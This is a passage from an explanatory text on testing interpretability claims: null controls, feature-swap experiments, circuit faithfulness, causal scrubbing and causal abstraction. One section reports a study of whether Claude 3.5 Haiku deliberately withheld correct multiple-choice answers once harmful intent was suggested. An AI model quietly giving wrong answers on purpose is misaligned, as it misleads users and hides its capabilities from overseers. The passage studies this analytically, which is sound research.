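The researchers applied this test to ordinary trained BERT, using 1,000 film-review sentences and 100 random versions of the network. The probe did much better than guessing in every layer, but it was not statistically distinguishable from probes on the random networks in any layer. When the task was to identify parts of speech, only the middle layers passed. The test can also support a finding. Using a small Pythia model, the researchers predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The input vectors alone explained about 45% of the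 variation, and this fell to about 38% after random layers. The last layers of the trained model did clearly better than the random ones, so the model adds geographical information of its own.

For a whole feature chain, an untrained network is too weak a control. It can't answer "Austin", so outscoring it shows little more than that the trained model knows something about Texas. The paper also suggests milder controls, such as randomising one block of layers or using a partly trained version of the model. Another option is to keep the trained model but ask a question that doesn't require identifying the state, such as which football team plays in Dallas. Texas features would probably still be active. If the method produced the chain "Dallas, Texas, Cowboys", that would show how readily it supplies a middle step the question doesn't need.

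### Random directions in a trained model

A null control can also keep the model unchanged and randomise the dictionary. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B while limiting how much some parts could learn. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay close to its random starting point. Labels for these features scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for a normal autoencoder.

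The restricted autoencoder also matched the normal one on an intervention test, at 0.73 against 0.72. In this test, a program learns which features to copy from one word to another so that a single fact changes. It might have to make the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there.

However, keeping directions "close to random" still allows more learning than the phrase suggests. Each direction needed a cosine similarity of only 0.8 with its starting point, so it could also have a similarity of 0.6 with a direction orthogonal to that starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions usually have a similarity near zero, so 0.6 is a large value, and training could have turned each feature well toward something real.

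The versions with fully random parts are a cleaner control, and they did worse. With completely fixed directions, the intervention score was 0.57–0.62. When Korznikov and colleagues instead fixed the vectors that determine when each feature is active, it was 0.63, and only about 30% of the labels scored above 0.7. So learning helps, but an intervention score of 0.72 should be compared with roughly 0.6, not zero. They didn't test transcoders, where the gap could be different.

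### Random features in place of "Texas"

These experiments test whole dictionaries. A researcher can test the groups in a particular chain by intervening on other features from the same dictionary and checking whether they work just as well. Birardi and Paulo (2026) did this in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, with 44,596 interventions on Gemma 2 2B using a public cross-layer transcoder.

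The method first labels each feature by running four or five short prompts related to the original question. Judged by the Dallas prompt alone, one feature seemed to respond to "is". On the other prompts it was also active on "the" and "as", always just before "capital", so the method labelled it "say capital". Fixed rules sort features into types and group those with the same type and name. For the Dallas prompt, 458 of 1,182 features ended up in eight groups, including "Texas", "Dallas" and "say Austin".

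The test swaps features between two questions of the same form. To move from Indiana to Minnesota, for example, Birardi and Paulo start with a prompt about Fort Wayne, give the Indiana features negative values, and add the Minnesota features at up to 20 times their usual strength. The swap succeeds if the model's continuation contains the Minnesota answer, Saint Paul. Attention can change freely in response, so the graph's construction doesn't force the result.

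They compared the labelled features with two controls:

- **Random features:** the same number of features from the same layers, but from outside all the labelled groups.
- **Influential features:** the features with the most influence in the graph, taken in order until their combined influence matched that of the labelled features.

The answer to each question was a capital, the author who created a character, the founder of the company behind a product or a painter's first name.

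| Questions | Pairs | Labelled features | Random features | Influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US capitals | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Books | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Products | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Paintings | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The labelled features did best in all four areas, by a very large margin for capitals and books. The result for paintings is uncertain because the influential features were tested on only 56 of the 90 pairs. The labelled features succeeded on 16.1% of those 56, and the difference between the two groups could easily be luck.

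The 0.7% for random features on capitals can't be quite right either. It is meant to be the best of three random draws, but Birardi and Paulo also report an average of 4.6% for single draws, and the best of three can't be worse than the average. Both figures are far below 72.8%, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion.

### How much the search helped

The number of attempts each method had is a more serious concern. Every question involves three groups of features: the input (the city), the middle step (the state) and the answer (the capital). Birardi and Paulo tried all seven combinations of these groups for each pair, searched for a better strength when a swap failed, and kept the best result. For US capitals, the success rate depended heavily on this search.

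| Labelled features used | Success on US capitals |
|---|---|
| All three groups, standard strength | 31.4% |
| All three groups, best strength for each pair | 43.1% |
| State and capital only, standard strength | 43.6% |
| Best combination for each pair, standard strength | 69.8% |
| Best combination and best strength for each pair | 72.8% |

Both controls had the same search over strengths, and the random features also had three draws. But neither had the seven combinations, which account for most of the improvement. The fairest comparison in the paper therefore uses all three groups at the standard strength, with no search on either side.

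| Questions | Labelled features | Random features |
|---|---|---|
| US capitals | 31.4% | 4.6% |
| Books | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| Products | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Paintings | 4.4% | 0.0% |

The labels still win everywhere, though by much less. For books, a result of 77.8% shrinks to 6.7%.

A separate experiment shows how much the combinations can matter for a control. Birardi and Paulo kept Dallas as the target and started from each of the other 49 states. In an early version, the most influential features inherited the labels and were tried in all seven combinations. This succeeded for 63–82% of states, depending on how many features were used. When they removed both the labels and the combinations, success fell to 2–12%. They regard the later version as fair because the earlier one borrowed information from the labels. It did, but the later version also allowed fewer attempts. Dividing the influential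 features into three arbitrary groups and trying all seven combinations would match the number of attempts without using the labels.

One control in this experiment received the full search. Birardi and Paulo took 22 features that a person had selected and labelled for the Dallas graph, and shuffled the labels. Steering these features redirected the answer for 38 of the 49 states with the correct labels and for none with the shuffled labels. The features steered in the shuffled version had less influence on average, so the two conditions aren't perfectly matched, but this is good evidence that extra attempts alone don't produce success. Steering with automatic labels worked about as well as with human ones, succeeding for 40 of the 49 states, but it used about 97 features at a time compared with four.

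### What random features can do

Random features were bad at producing a chosen answer, but at the standard strength they removed the original answer in 74–88% of cases across the four areas. The labelled features removed it in 93% of cases for capitals but only 38–64% in the other three areas, where they did worse than random features.

Many experiments on feature chains suppress a group of features and check whether the answer goes away. In this setting, a completely false story would pass that check about four times in five, because a large enough disturbance will remove almost any answer. A prediction about a specific new answer is much harder to satisfy by accident, since "Saint Paul" is unlikely to appear unless the features have something to do with Saint Paul.

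Even so, a successful swap doesn't always test the chain. Suppose a researcher amplifies only the "say Saint Paul" features and the model says "Saint Paul". This confirms the label on those features, but the swap would also work in a model that went from Fort Wayne to its answer without identifying a state. Birardi and Paulo count a swap as successful whichever combination produced it, so the 72.8% may include swaps like this one.

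Their results for swapping single groups of features are more informative. On US capitals, swapping only the answer features succeeded on 19.8% of pairs, and swapping only the state features succeeded on 24.1%. On the book questions, swapping only the book features succeeded on 63.3%, and swapping only the author features succeeded on 10.0%. When swapping the middle step alone works, the model must have turned the new state or book into the matching answer. Like the earlier swaps in Claude, this supports the link from the middle step to the answer more than mediation. Birardi and Paulo present the swaps as a check on the labels, and the swaps are much better evidence for the labels than for the whole chain.

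### Ruling out rival explanations

A control with random features shows how a story with no basis would score. An explanation also has to beat other plausible explanations, which requires experiments where they predict different results. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) gives a good example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, though it describes the results as preliminary, like something a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

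The researchers wrote 129 two-option multiple-choice questions, and Claude answered all of them correctly. When they added a statement suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%. Several internal processes could produce this drop, so the drop alone doesn't show that Claude was deliberately withholding the right answer. The researchers tested three of these processes.

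| Explanation | What it predicts | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude no longer recognises the right answer | The "correct answer" feature moves to the wrong option | It was still more active on the right option in about 93% of cases |
| Claude selects the right answer, then a later step reverses it | The attention heads that select answers still favour the right option | They often favoured the wrong option |
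| Refusal features disrupt the selection | Suppressing them restores the right answer | Suppressing one refusal feature raised accuracy to 93% |

The feature in the last row is usually active when Claude notices a harmful request and offers an alternative. The researchers also suppressed it only where it affected what certain middle-layer attention heads looked for, and got the same result. This makes it less likely that the feature restored the answers through some unrelated route.

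They didn't report a control in which they suppressed an unrelated feature by the same amount. The omission matters less here than it would in an experiment that only removes an answer. With two options, random damage should leave accuracy near 50%, so it is a poor explanation for a rise to 93%.

The refusal feature interacted strongly with features that detect harmful phrases, and together they reduced attention to the correct option. The researchers found almost no interaction between the refusal feature and the "correct answer" feature in the attention heads, so the obvious explanation, that the first acts against the second, was wrong. To judge the strength of the interaction with the harmful-phrase features, they measured 1,000 random pairs of features in a standard answer-selecting head. The interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average of those pairs.

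If such values follow a normal distribution, only about 1 random pair in 3,000 would be that extreme. But the researchers chose this refusal feature partly for its strong negative interactions, and a search through several thousand pairs should turn up one that extreme by chance. The interventions are better evidence, because luck in choosing the feature wouldn't explain why suppressing it restores the answers.

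Parts of the account are still unclear. Suppressing the harm-detection feature on the right option didn't reliably restore accuracy. Boosting it on the wrong option did, raising accuracy to 81%, but this required changing more layers, including earlier ones. Anthropic's researchers suggest that harm detection may be spread over many features and layers. They also found that error terms interact with the refusal feature.

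The 48.1% score also fits poorly with deliberate withholding. A model that always chose the wrong option on purpose would score close to 0%, while one whose answer selection was scrambled would score about 50%. Claude might still withhold the answer on only some questions, but we can't determine this from the total score. The base model, from before Claude's training as an assistant, scored 100% even with the harmful statements. This makes it a useful null control: if an analysis found the same disruption there, we would know that what it had found doesn't affect the answers.

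### Predictions fixed in advance

A control loses much of its value if the researcher can adjust the explanation after seeing the results. The safest approach is to settle the explanation on one set of prompts and test it on another, as Birardi and Paulo partly did. They developed their labelling rules on questions about capitals and a few other trial cases, and fixed the thresholds before the main experiments. They then applied the rules unchanged to books, products and paintings. Success rates varied widely across these subjects, which is more informative about the method than another result on capitals would have been.

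Tests in the new areas also showed that one measure did not reliably distinguish labelled features from random ones. Birardi and Paulo had taken swaps that at first lowered the scores of both the old and new answers, but lowered the new one less, and checked how often the new answer's score later rose above its original level. On capitals, it did so for 92% of swaps with labelled features and 29% with random ones. On books, the figures were 92% and 89%, so they stopped using this as a main measure.

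Other choices were less strict. They loosened the rule for what counts as a success after reading answers that an earlier rule had marked as failures. Many of those answers were correct, and they applied the new rule to the controls as well, but a rule made this way needs testing on answers nobody has read. Choosing the best combination for each pair has the same problem, since the choice depends on the result it is meant to predict. Because the best combination seemed to depend mostly on the target state, they could avoid this by choosing one for Minnesota using half of the starting states and reporting how well it works on the other half.

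A similar test works for labels. In a study on the Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers compared features that all seemed to mean "blue". One turned out to concern red, green and blue as a group, and another concerned naming the colour blue. Of these two, only suppressing the second changed the model's answer from "blue" to "red". To test whether such effects could be predicted more generally, the researchers gave Claude Opus different kinds of information about similar sets of features and asked it to rank the features by how likely each was to change the answer. If a label improves these predictions, it contains information about what the feature does, not just about the texts where it is active.

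Researchers in fields such as psychology use preregistration, publishing their hypothesis and planned analysis before they collect the data. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends this for interpretability too, but exempts exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses. To preregister a test of the Dallas chain, researchers could specify the Texas features, the strength of the intervention, 40 cities not used to find the chain, and the expected answer for each city. They would also specify how many random groups of features to try and what result would count against the chain.

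## Testing a complete explanation, and why several can pass

A chain can pass every test of its separate steps and still leave out much of what produces the answer. In the invented Dallas example, both arrows were real, but the city also affected the answer by a route that avoided Texas. To find omissions like this, researchers test the whole explanation at once. They keep only the parts it includes, or scramble everything it treats as irrelevant, and check whether the model still behaves the same way. These tests are much better at exposing incomplete explanations than at showing that an explanation is the only one that fits.

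### Three criteria for a circuit

The simplest tests apply to circuits. A circuit is a selection of a model's components and connections that supposedly performs a task, such as choosing the right name in the earlier sentences about Mary and John. Wang and colleagues, who published a circuit for this task in GPT-2 Small in 2022, judged it by three criteria:

- A circuit is faithful if it behaves like the whole model when everything else is ablated.
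- It is complete if it contains everything the model uses for the task, including backups. Removing the same parts from the circuit and from the model should then have the same effect.
- It is minimal if it contains nothing unnecessary.

The earlier network with two routes to "Austin", either of which was enough for an output of 1, shows why faithfulness isn't sufficient.

| Circuit | Output | Output without the Texas route | Output without the direct route |
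|---|---|---|---|
| Both routes (the whole network) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Texas route only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Direct route only | 1 | 1 | 0 |

All three circuits are perfectly faithful, but only the first is complete. The first also seems to fail the test of minimality, because removing either route alone makes no difference. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by counting a part as necessary if removing it matters once some other parts are gone. But researchers then have to search through combinations of parts, and the number of combinations grows very quickly.

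### Hypothesis tests for circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replace this search with statistical tests. Three of the tests are strict:

- **Equivalence:** On a random prompt, the circuit and the whole model should be about equally likely to do better. The test tolerates anything from 40% to 60%.
- **Independence:** With the circuit removed, the rest of the model should know nothing about the task. Its scores on different prompts should therefore be unrelated to the whole model's scores.
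- **Minimality:** The researchers add random paths to the circuit and measure how much it matters when they remove an edge from one of them. Removing an edge of the original circuit should matter more than removing nearly all of these random ones.

The tests covered six circuits from earlier research. Two were synthetic, meaning someone had written a known program directly into a model's weights. The other four came from trained models.

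| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two synthetic circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Naming the next variable in Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Choosing the right name | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two circuits that failed every test were the only ones from GPT-2 Small. The other two trained models were much smaller, so the tests may be harder to pass in larger models. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the researchers didn't detect a problem, and they didn't measure how often these tests miss one.

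The circuits still have some value despite these failures. Shi and colleagues found that the two from GPT-2 Small were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. However, they could remove about 20% of the edges from the name circuit, and about half from the year circuit, with little loss of faithfulness. A diagram of either circuit would therefore include many unnecessary connections.

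### How the ablation method changes the score

Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit recovered 87% of GPT-2 Small's preference for the right name over the wrong one. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* shows how much that figure depends on seemingly minor experimental details.

| Change to the experiment | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate individual connections instead of whole components | Much higher |
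| Ablate at every token position, not just those outside the circuit | Lower |
| Insert values from other prompts instead of average values | Lower, though clearly so only for whole components |
| Calculate the average values from more prompts | Higher |
| Work out a percentage for each prompt, then average the percentages | Higher |

Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others gave scores below zero. The version that best matched the original description of the circuit used individual connections at particular positions, and its median score was well above 100%. That circuit favored the right name more strongly than the whole model did, so it must have left out something that normally makes the model favor that name less.

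A simple example shows the arithmetic behind the last row of the table. Suppose the model's preference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's preference is 2 on both. Dividing the circuit's total by the model's gives 4/5, or 80%. Dividing for each prompt separately gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%. The circuit is wrong on both prompts, but neither the 80% nor the 125% shows this. The actual name circuit also matched the model reasonably well on average but differed from it on many individual prompts.

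The choice of ablation can change which circuit is correct. One synthetic model calculates the proportion of tokens so far that are the letter x, which requires each token's position. Zero ablation deletes that information, so the connection that carries it has to be in the circuit. Inserting a value from another prompt leaves the information intact, because positions are the same in every prompt, so the connection can be left out. Earlier researchers had defined the correct circuit by zero ablation but searched for it using values from other prompts, and their automatic methods seemed to fail. When the definition matched the search, all three methods found the circuit perfectly.

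Similarly, a researcher can't test the "say a capital" features with values from prompts that all ask for a capital, as explained earlier. A faithfulness score therefore means little unless the researcher specifies the ablation method and comparison prompts.

### Circuits that change with the data

These results come from 2024 and mostly from one old model, but newer methods and models have similar problems. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, searched for circuits in GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. They repeated each search on 100 resampled sets of prompts, drawn at random from the original set with some prompts repeated and others left out. To compare two circuits, they used the Jaccard index:

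overlap = edges in both circuits / edges in at least one of them

The average overlap was 0.56. At that level, two circuits of 20 edges each would share about 14 edges. Circuits from newly generated or reworded prompts overlapped more, at about 0.8.

Some of this variation comes from the model itself. The researchers measured the exact effect of every connection in GPT-2 Small on the name task and found that a typical connection's effect varied between prompts by about half its average size. The fast approximation that most circuit searches use was noisier, and its variation was often larger than the average effect. Using more prompts would give a steadier average but would still hide real differences between prompts.

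Changing the search settings could matter even more. On the task of choosing a later year, the search found a circuit of 28 edges in one version of Llama under one group of settings and 10 edges under another. The two groups differed in how they combined scores across prompts and what they substituted for an ablated value. The circuits shared only three edges, but each disagreed with the whole model on about 20% of prompts, so their error rates gave no reason to prefer either.

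On the name task, the overlap between circuits could be as low as one edge in 14. This is less troubling because those circuits all disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, so none was a credible explanation. Méloux and colleagues also counted every edge equally, so circuits with low overlap could still share their most important edges. They tested only one family of search methods.

### Causal scrubbing

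A circuit identifies the parts that matter but needn't specify what they do. Causal scrubbing tests both claims together. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from an AI safety research group, starts with a hypothesis in the form of a simple diagram whose nodes correspond to parts of the model. If the hypothesis is right, two kinds of replacement should be harmless:

- replacing a relevant part's value with its value on any input that is equivalent under the hypothesis, such as another city in Texas
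- replacing an irrelevant part's value with its value on any input at all

The algorithm makes as many of these replacements as it can in a single run:

1. Pick a random reference prompt and start at the output.
2. For each relevant part that feeds the output, pick a random prompt that is equivalent to the reference prompt for that part.
3. Pick one more random prompt, and use it for all the irrelevant parts that feed the output.
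4. Treat the inputs to each relevant part in the same way, working backwards until the tokens of the prompt.
5. Run the model with all these values and measure its loss.
6. Repeat with many reference prompts and average the results.

The score is the share of the model's performance that survives:

performance recovered = (shuffled loss − scrubbed loss) / (shuffled loss − normal loss)

where the shuffled loss is the model's loss when the right answers are randomly reassigned among the prompts.

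To test whether part of a model is irrelevant to a task, Redwood Research prefers to replace the part's value with one from another real input, rather than with zero or an average. Calling a part irrelevant usually means that it carries no information the task needs, which may be true even if the model would break without it. A value from another prompt is normal for that part but has no connection to the right answer.

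### Scrubbing the Dallas chain

Suppose the hypothesis is that a model uses the city only to find the state, and then uses only the state to choose the capital. For a reference prompt about Dallas, one scrubbed run might look like this:

| Part of the model | Prompt that supplies its value | Why this should be harmless |
|---|---|---|
| State features | Houston | Houston is also in Texas |
| City information that feeds the state features | Houston, in a different wording | The city is the same |
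| Everything else that feeds the state features | Miami | Supposedly irrelevant |
| Everything else that feeds the answer | Oakland | Supposedly irrelevant |

If the hypothesis is right, the model should still answer "Austin". If the model also uses a direct route from city to capital, the Oakland prompt will push it towards "Sacramento".

The invented scores from the earlier mediation example show how this would affect the result. To keep the arithmetic short, we use only two prompts, Dallas and Oakland, and measure the right answer's logit minus the wrong answer's instead of the loss.

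| Reference prompt | State features | Everything else | Lead of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | Texas | Dallas | 6 |
| Dallas | Texas | Oakland | 1 |
| Oakland | California | Oakland | 5 |
| Oakland | California | Dallas | −2 |

The average lead is 2.5 with scrubbing, 5.5 in ordinary runs and 0 when the answers are shuffled, so the hypothesis recovers 2.5/5.5, or 45%. If the hypothesis included the direct route, it would rule out the swaps in the second and fourth rows, and the score would rise to 100%.

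Researchers can raise the score of any hypothesis by making it less specific. For example, a hypothesis that treats every detail of the prompt as relevant permits no swaps, so it always scores 100%. A high score is therefore impressive only if the hypothesis permitted many swaps.

The choice of prompts matters too. With one city per state, scrubbing can't test whether the "Texas" features represent Texas or just Dallas.

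### What scrubbing found and what it misses

Redwood Research first applied causal scrubbing to a small transformer they had already studied by other means, which checks whether brackets are balanced. Their less specific hypotheses recovered 84% or 88% of its performance, depending on which details they included, while the most detailed one recovered 72%.

They also tested the standard account of the induction heads described earlier, which look for a previous occurrence of the current word. In a two-layer model, a simple version of this account recovered only 35%. The score rose to 86% when they expanded the account so that the heads compared three consecutive tokens instead of one and information could travel along more paths. The simple account was appealing and partly right, but it omitted most of what the model needed to perform well.

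It is hard to say how good 86% is. A few months later, one of the researchers wrote that they had thought they knew how to interpret these numbers but were "pretty confused about this". In another comment, the author Buck Shlegeris described negative results about interpretability as the work's main contribution and said they led the team to give up interpretability research.

Scrubbing can also pass a false hypothesis. If two properties always occur together in the prompts, scrubbing can't show which one a feature represents. A hypothesis may score too well if it omits parts that suppress the mechanism it describes. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* reports that, in tests on artificial networks with known answers, some wrong hypotheses recovered the full loss because scrubbing improved the output on some inputs and worsened it on others. Comparing the outputs input by input, as well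 as on average, would expose this.

The level of detail in a hypothesis determines which rival explanations causal scrubbing can rule out. A comment on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* describes a model that sorts a list by merging. Scrubbing should reject a hypothesis that specifies the intermediate steps of a different sorting method, but it can't tell the methods apart if the hypothesis treats sorting as a single step.

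### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a more formal account of what it means for a model to carry out an algorithm. The algorithm for Dallas has two lines:

- state = the state that contains the city
- answer = the capital of that state

The researcher also needs a map that translates the model's internal values into the algorithm's variables. For example, it might translate strong activity in certain features into "state = Texas". The algorithm is an abstraction of the model if changing the model and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating first and then making the corresponding change in the algorithm.

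The usual test is an interchange intervention, which takes a base input and a source input:

1. Run the algorithm on the base input, Dallas, but set "state" to its value for the source input, Oakland. The algorithm answers "Sacramento".
2. Run the model on the Dallas prompt, but copy in the values that represent the state from the Oakland run.
3. Check whether the model also answers "Sacramento".

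Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs for which the model and the algorithm agree. In the invented example, the Oakland prompt with Texas features gives "Austin", as the algorithm predicts. The Dallas prompt with California features also gives "Austin", but the algorithm predicts "Sacramento". The accuracy on these two pairs is 50%. This is the earlier swap test, but with every pair counted and all values at their ordinary strength.

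The hard part is finding the map between parts of the model and variables. Researchers once had to choose it themselves, and Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out that a wrong choice could miss a real structure. Distributed alignment search, the method in the earlier dispute over "illusions", finds the map by training instead. This makes the search less likely to miss a real structure, but more likely to find one where none exists.

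### Thousands of explanations for one small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines how many explanations can pass such tests, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. The first network computed a XOR b and had two hidden layers of three neurons each. The researchers searched for explanations in two ways.

In one search, researchers first ran every possible part of the network on its own and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they then listed every consistent way to interpret its neurons as logic gates such as AND and OR. They found about 536 interpretations per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total.

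The other search started with algorithms. XOR can be written as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a", and a network could compute it either way. The researchers listed 56 such formulas and tested two. Both had perfect interchange intervention accuracy, and together they fitted the network in 159 different ways.

These totals overstate the number of distinct explanations, because they count the same algorithm twice when it is in two different places. But two different algorithms passed the same test perfectly, so passing it doesn't prove that a network uses a particular one.

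As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started with algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match between an algorithm and the network. The true numbers are higher because the search covered only the sparser circuits.

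Language models may have fewer valid explanations. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, though it did not clearly keep falling beyond four gates. A language model must use the same components for far more than four tasks. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. The researchers acknowledge that their networks are very different from language models, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale should show why.

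### When the map does all the work

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a more sweeping result about causal abstraction. If the map can be as complicated as the researcher likes, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that performs it. The proof has five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all finite texts can.
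- Different inputs always put each layer in different states, so no information about the input disappears.
- Every layer has some state that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network gives the right answers on the task.

The second and third conditions matter most. Suppose "Dallas" and "Oakland" put a layer in two different states, neither of which has anything to do with Texas or California. A complicated map can act as a lookup table that translates the Dallas state into "Texas". When the researcher changes "Texas" to "California", the map can put the layer in a state that makes later layers output "Sacramento". The intervention succeeds even though all the information about U.S. states and their capitals is in the map.

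Sutter and colleagues consider the conditions reasonable for language models, though the third may fail in some cases. Their experiments suggest the last condition isn't needed in practice. They used Pythia language models of four sizes and a version of the name task, with an algorithm that first determines the order of the names. With a flexible map, models with random weights reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy. The algorithm also fitted the two smallest trained models, which can't do the task.

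The theorem guarantees only that a map exists, not that training will find it. On a different task, accuracy for one of the three algorithms never rose much above 50%, probably because the trained maps weren't powerful enough. On the name task, accuracy was low for names the map hadn't seen in training. This supports the earlier advice to test the map on new examples, such as cities not used to train it.

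The usual reply is to restrict the map. Distributed alignment search permits only linear maps, which can rotate the model's internal state but can't store a lookup table. In the largest Pythia model tested, a linear map's accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task and approached perfect only once the model was fully trained, while a complicated map was nearly perfect from the start. So restricting the map makes a good result informative again.

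Allowing only linear maps assumes that the model represents the relevant information linearly, but there is evidence that models represent some concepts in other ways. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complicated a map should be. Even their linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that a linear map can also learn part of the answer.

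A feature chain allows less of this freedom. Training fixes the features' directions before anyone proposes a chain, so an analyst can't adjust them to fit the label "Texas". The analyst can still choose which features to group under that label, and a large dictionary has many to choose from.

### Four ways to go wrong

These problems have different causes and need different remedies. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four types of failure, which the table applies to the Dallas chain.

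| Failure | What it means | Dallas example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on chance or on incidental choices | Another sample of cities gives a different set of "Texas" features |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits poorly | No single chain fits well because the model uses several routes at once |
| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | A chain through Texas and a direct link both predict every result |
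| Mismatch between measurement and claim | The experiment measures something other than what the claim is about | A classifier can read "Texas" inside the model, and the researcher concludes that the model uses it |

More data and corrections for multiple tests help with estimation error, and comparisons with random networks catch much of the mismatch. Readers can at least see a poor fit if researchers report it. The paper treats non-identifiability as the most fundamental of the four problems, because even unlimited data from the same experiment would not rule out any of the explanations that pass.

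Several explanations can pass the same test for two reasons, underspecification and overdetermination. Underspecification means the permitted explanations are so flexible that many fit the same data. It mainly affects methods that predict something from a model's internal values, such as probes. The remedy is to permit fewer explanations, for example by restricting causal abstraction to linear maps. Overdetermination means the model contains several mechanisms, each enough to produce the behaviour. It mainly affects ablation and circuit searches, and the remedy is to run more revealing experiments.

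The paper illustrates overdetermination with a network much like the one with two routes to "Austin". A faithfulness test accepts the Texas route alone, the direct route alone, or both together. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out the correct explanation, which includes both routes, and leaves the two single-route explanations tied. Any other rule that treats the interchangeable routes alike would also leave them tied.

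The earlier experiment of restoring one route at a time rules out the two single-route circuits and leaves the circuit with both routes. With only the Texas route on, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only the direct route predicts 0 because it omits the Texas route. Switching on only the direct route rules out the circuit with only the Texas route in the same way.

Extra experiments can only reduce the number of explanations that fit perfectly. In a large model, though, nobody knows in advance which experiments will separate the remaining candidates. The paper recommends reporting every explanation that still fits, instead of picking one, until someone finds those experiments. For the Dallas prompt, a researcher with only faithfulness scores might have to report that the Texas route and the direct route are each enough to produce "Austin", and that the scores don't show whether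 the model uses one or both.

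## How much testing does an explanation need?

A researcher could test the Dallas chain for years without ruling out every rival explanation, so researchers have to decide how much evidence is enough. They disagree, largely because they want explanations for different purposes.

### Testing what the claim relies on

Ameisen, Lindsey and their colleagues, who wrote Anthropic's 2025 circuit papers, use graphs as a source of hypotheses. They try to confirm only the boxes and arrows that matter to their account. In the Dallas case, they claimed that Claude identifies the state and uses it to find the capital, so they tested this by swapping the state features. The claim doesn't depend on exactly which features belong in the "say a capital" group, so they could leave that open.

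This approach also affects the order of the work. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) write that Lindsey's team starts with an interesting question or behaviour and tries one method after another until they understand it. Lindsey told them that objective tests are useful as a final check but not much help along the way.

This approach is weak because the people who propose an explanation also decide which parts of it matter. An analyst who favors the route through Texas may dismiss the direct edge from "Dallas" to "say Austin" as a detail. The best reply is to limit the claim. Lindsey and colleagues claimed only that two-step reasoning exists alongside a shortcut, which could be true even if the shortcut contributes most to the answer.

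### Finding the actual mechanism

Olah wants more than this from an explanation because of the switch from sparse autoencoders to transcoders. An autoencoder's awkward description of a model's states makes them harder to understand, but it isn't false. A transcoder also describes the steps between states, and it can get those wrong, as in Olah's toy model of absolute values. Olah admits underappreciating how big a change this was.

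A substitute that computes its answers differently from the original model may also behave differently on unfamiliar inputs, where people most need to trust an explanation. Olah therefore separates faithfulness from simplicity. If a model represents a quantity along a curve and a transcoder approximates that curve with dozens of separate features, the graph will be cluttered but can still be accurate. Olah calls this kind of problem a "tax" on understanding, whereas a transcoder with the wrong mechanism undermines the reason for doing the research.

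But researchers may be unable to tell when they have found the actual mechanism. In the tiny XOR networks from the previous section, researchers could examine every neuron and still found thousands of explanations that passed their tests. Cammarata suggests using AI agents to test explanations of a network's own neurons on a large scale, but the XOR explanations also described the network's own neurons, so several competing explanations might still pass.

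Olah thinks faithfulness is probably a matter of degree. Researchers can measure which of two transcoders responds to changes more like the original does, even without knowing the full mechanism. This makes the goal more realistic, but Olah doesn't say how faithful a transcoder has to be before we should believe a chain built from it.

### Judging an explanation by its predictions

Méloux and co-authors, in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, give up the search for one true algorithm. They treat an explanation as a simpler model that stands in for the network, and judge it by how well it answers questions about what the network would do. The researcher has to specify three things:

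- the questions, and how much weight each one gets
- the kinds of explanation allowed, such as circuits or simple algorithms
- the way to measure wrong answers

The choice of questions can determine which explanation better predicts the model's answers. In the invented mediation example, patching the state features between the Dallas and Oakland prompts produced four runs. The table compares the model's answers with the predictions of two explanations.

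| City in the prompt | State features | Model's answer | Prediction if only the state features matter | Prediction if only the city matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | Texas | Austin | Austin | Austin |
| Dallas | California | Austin | Sacramento | Austin |
| Oakland | California | Sacramento | Sacramento | Sacramento |
| Oakland | Texas | Austin | Austin | Sacramento |

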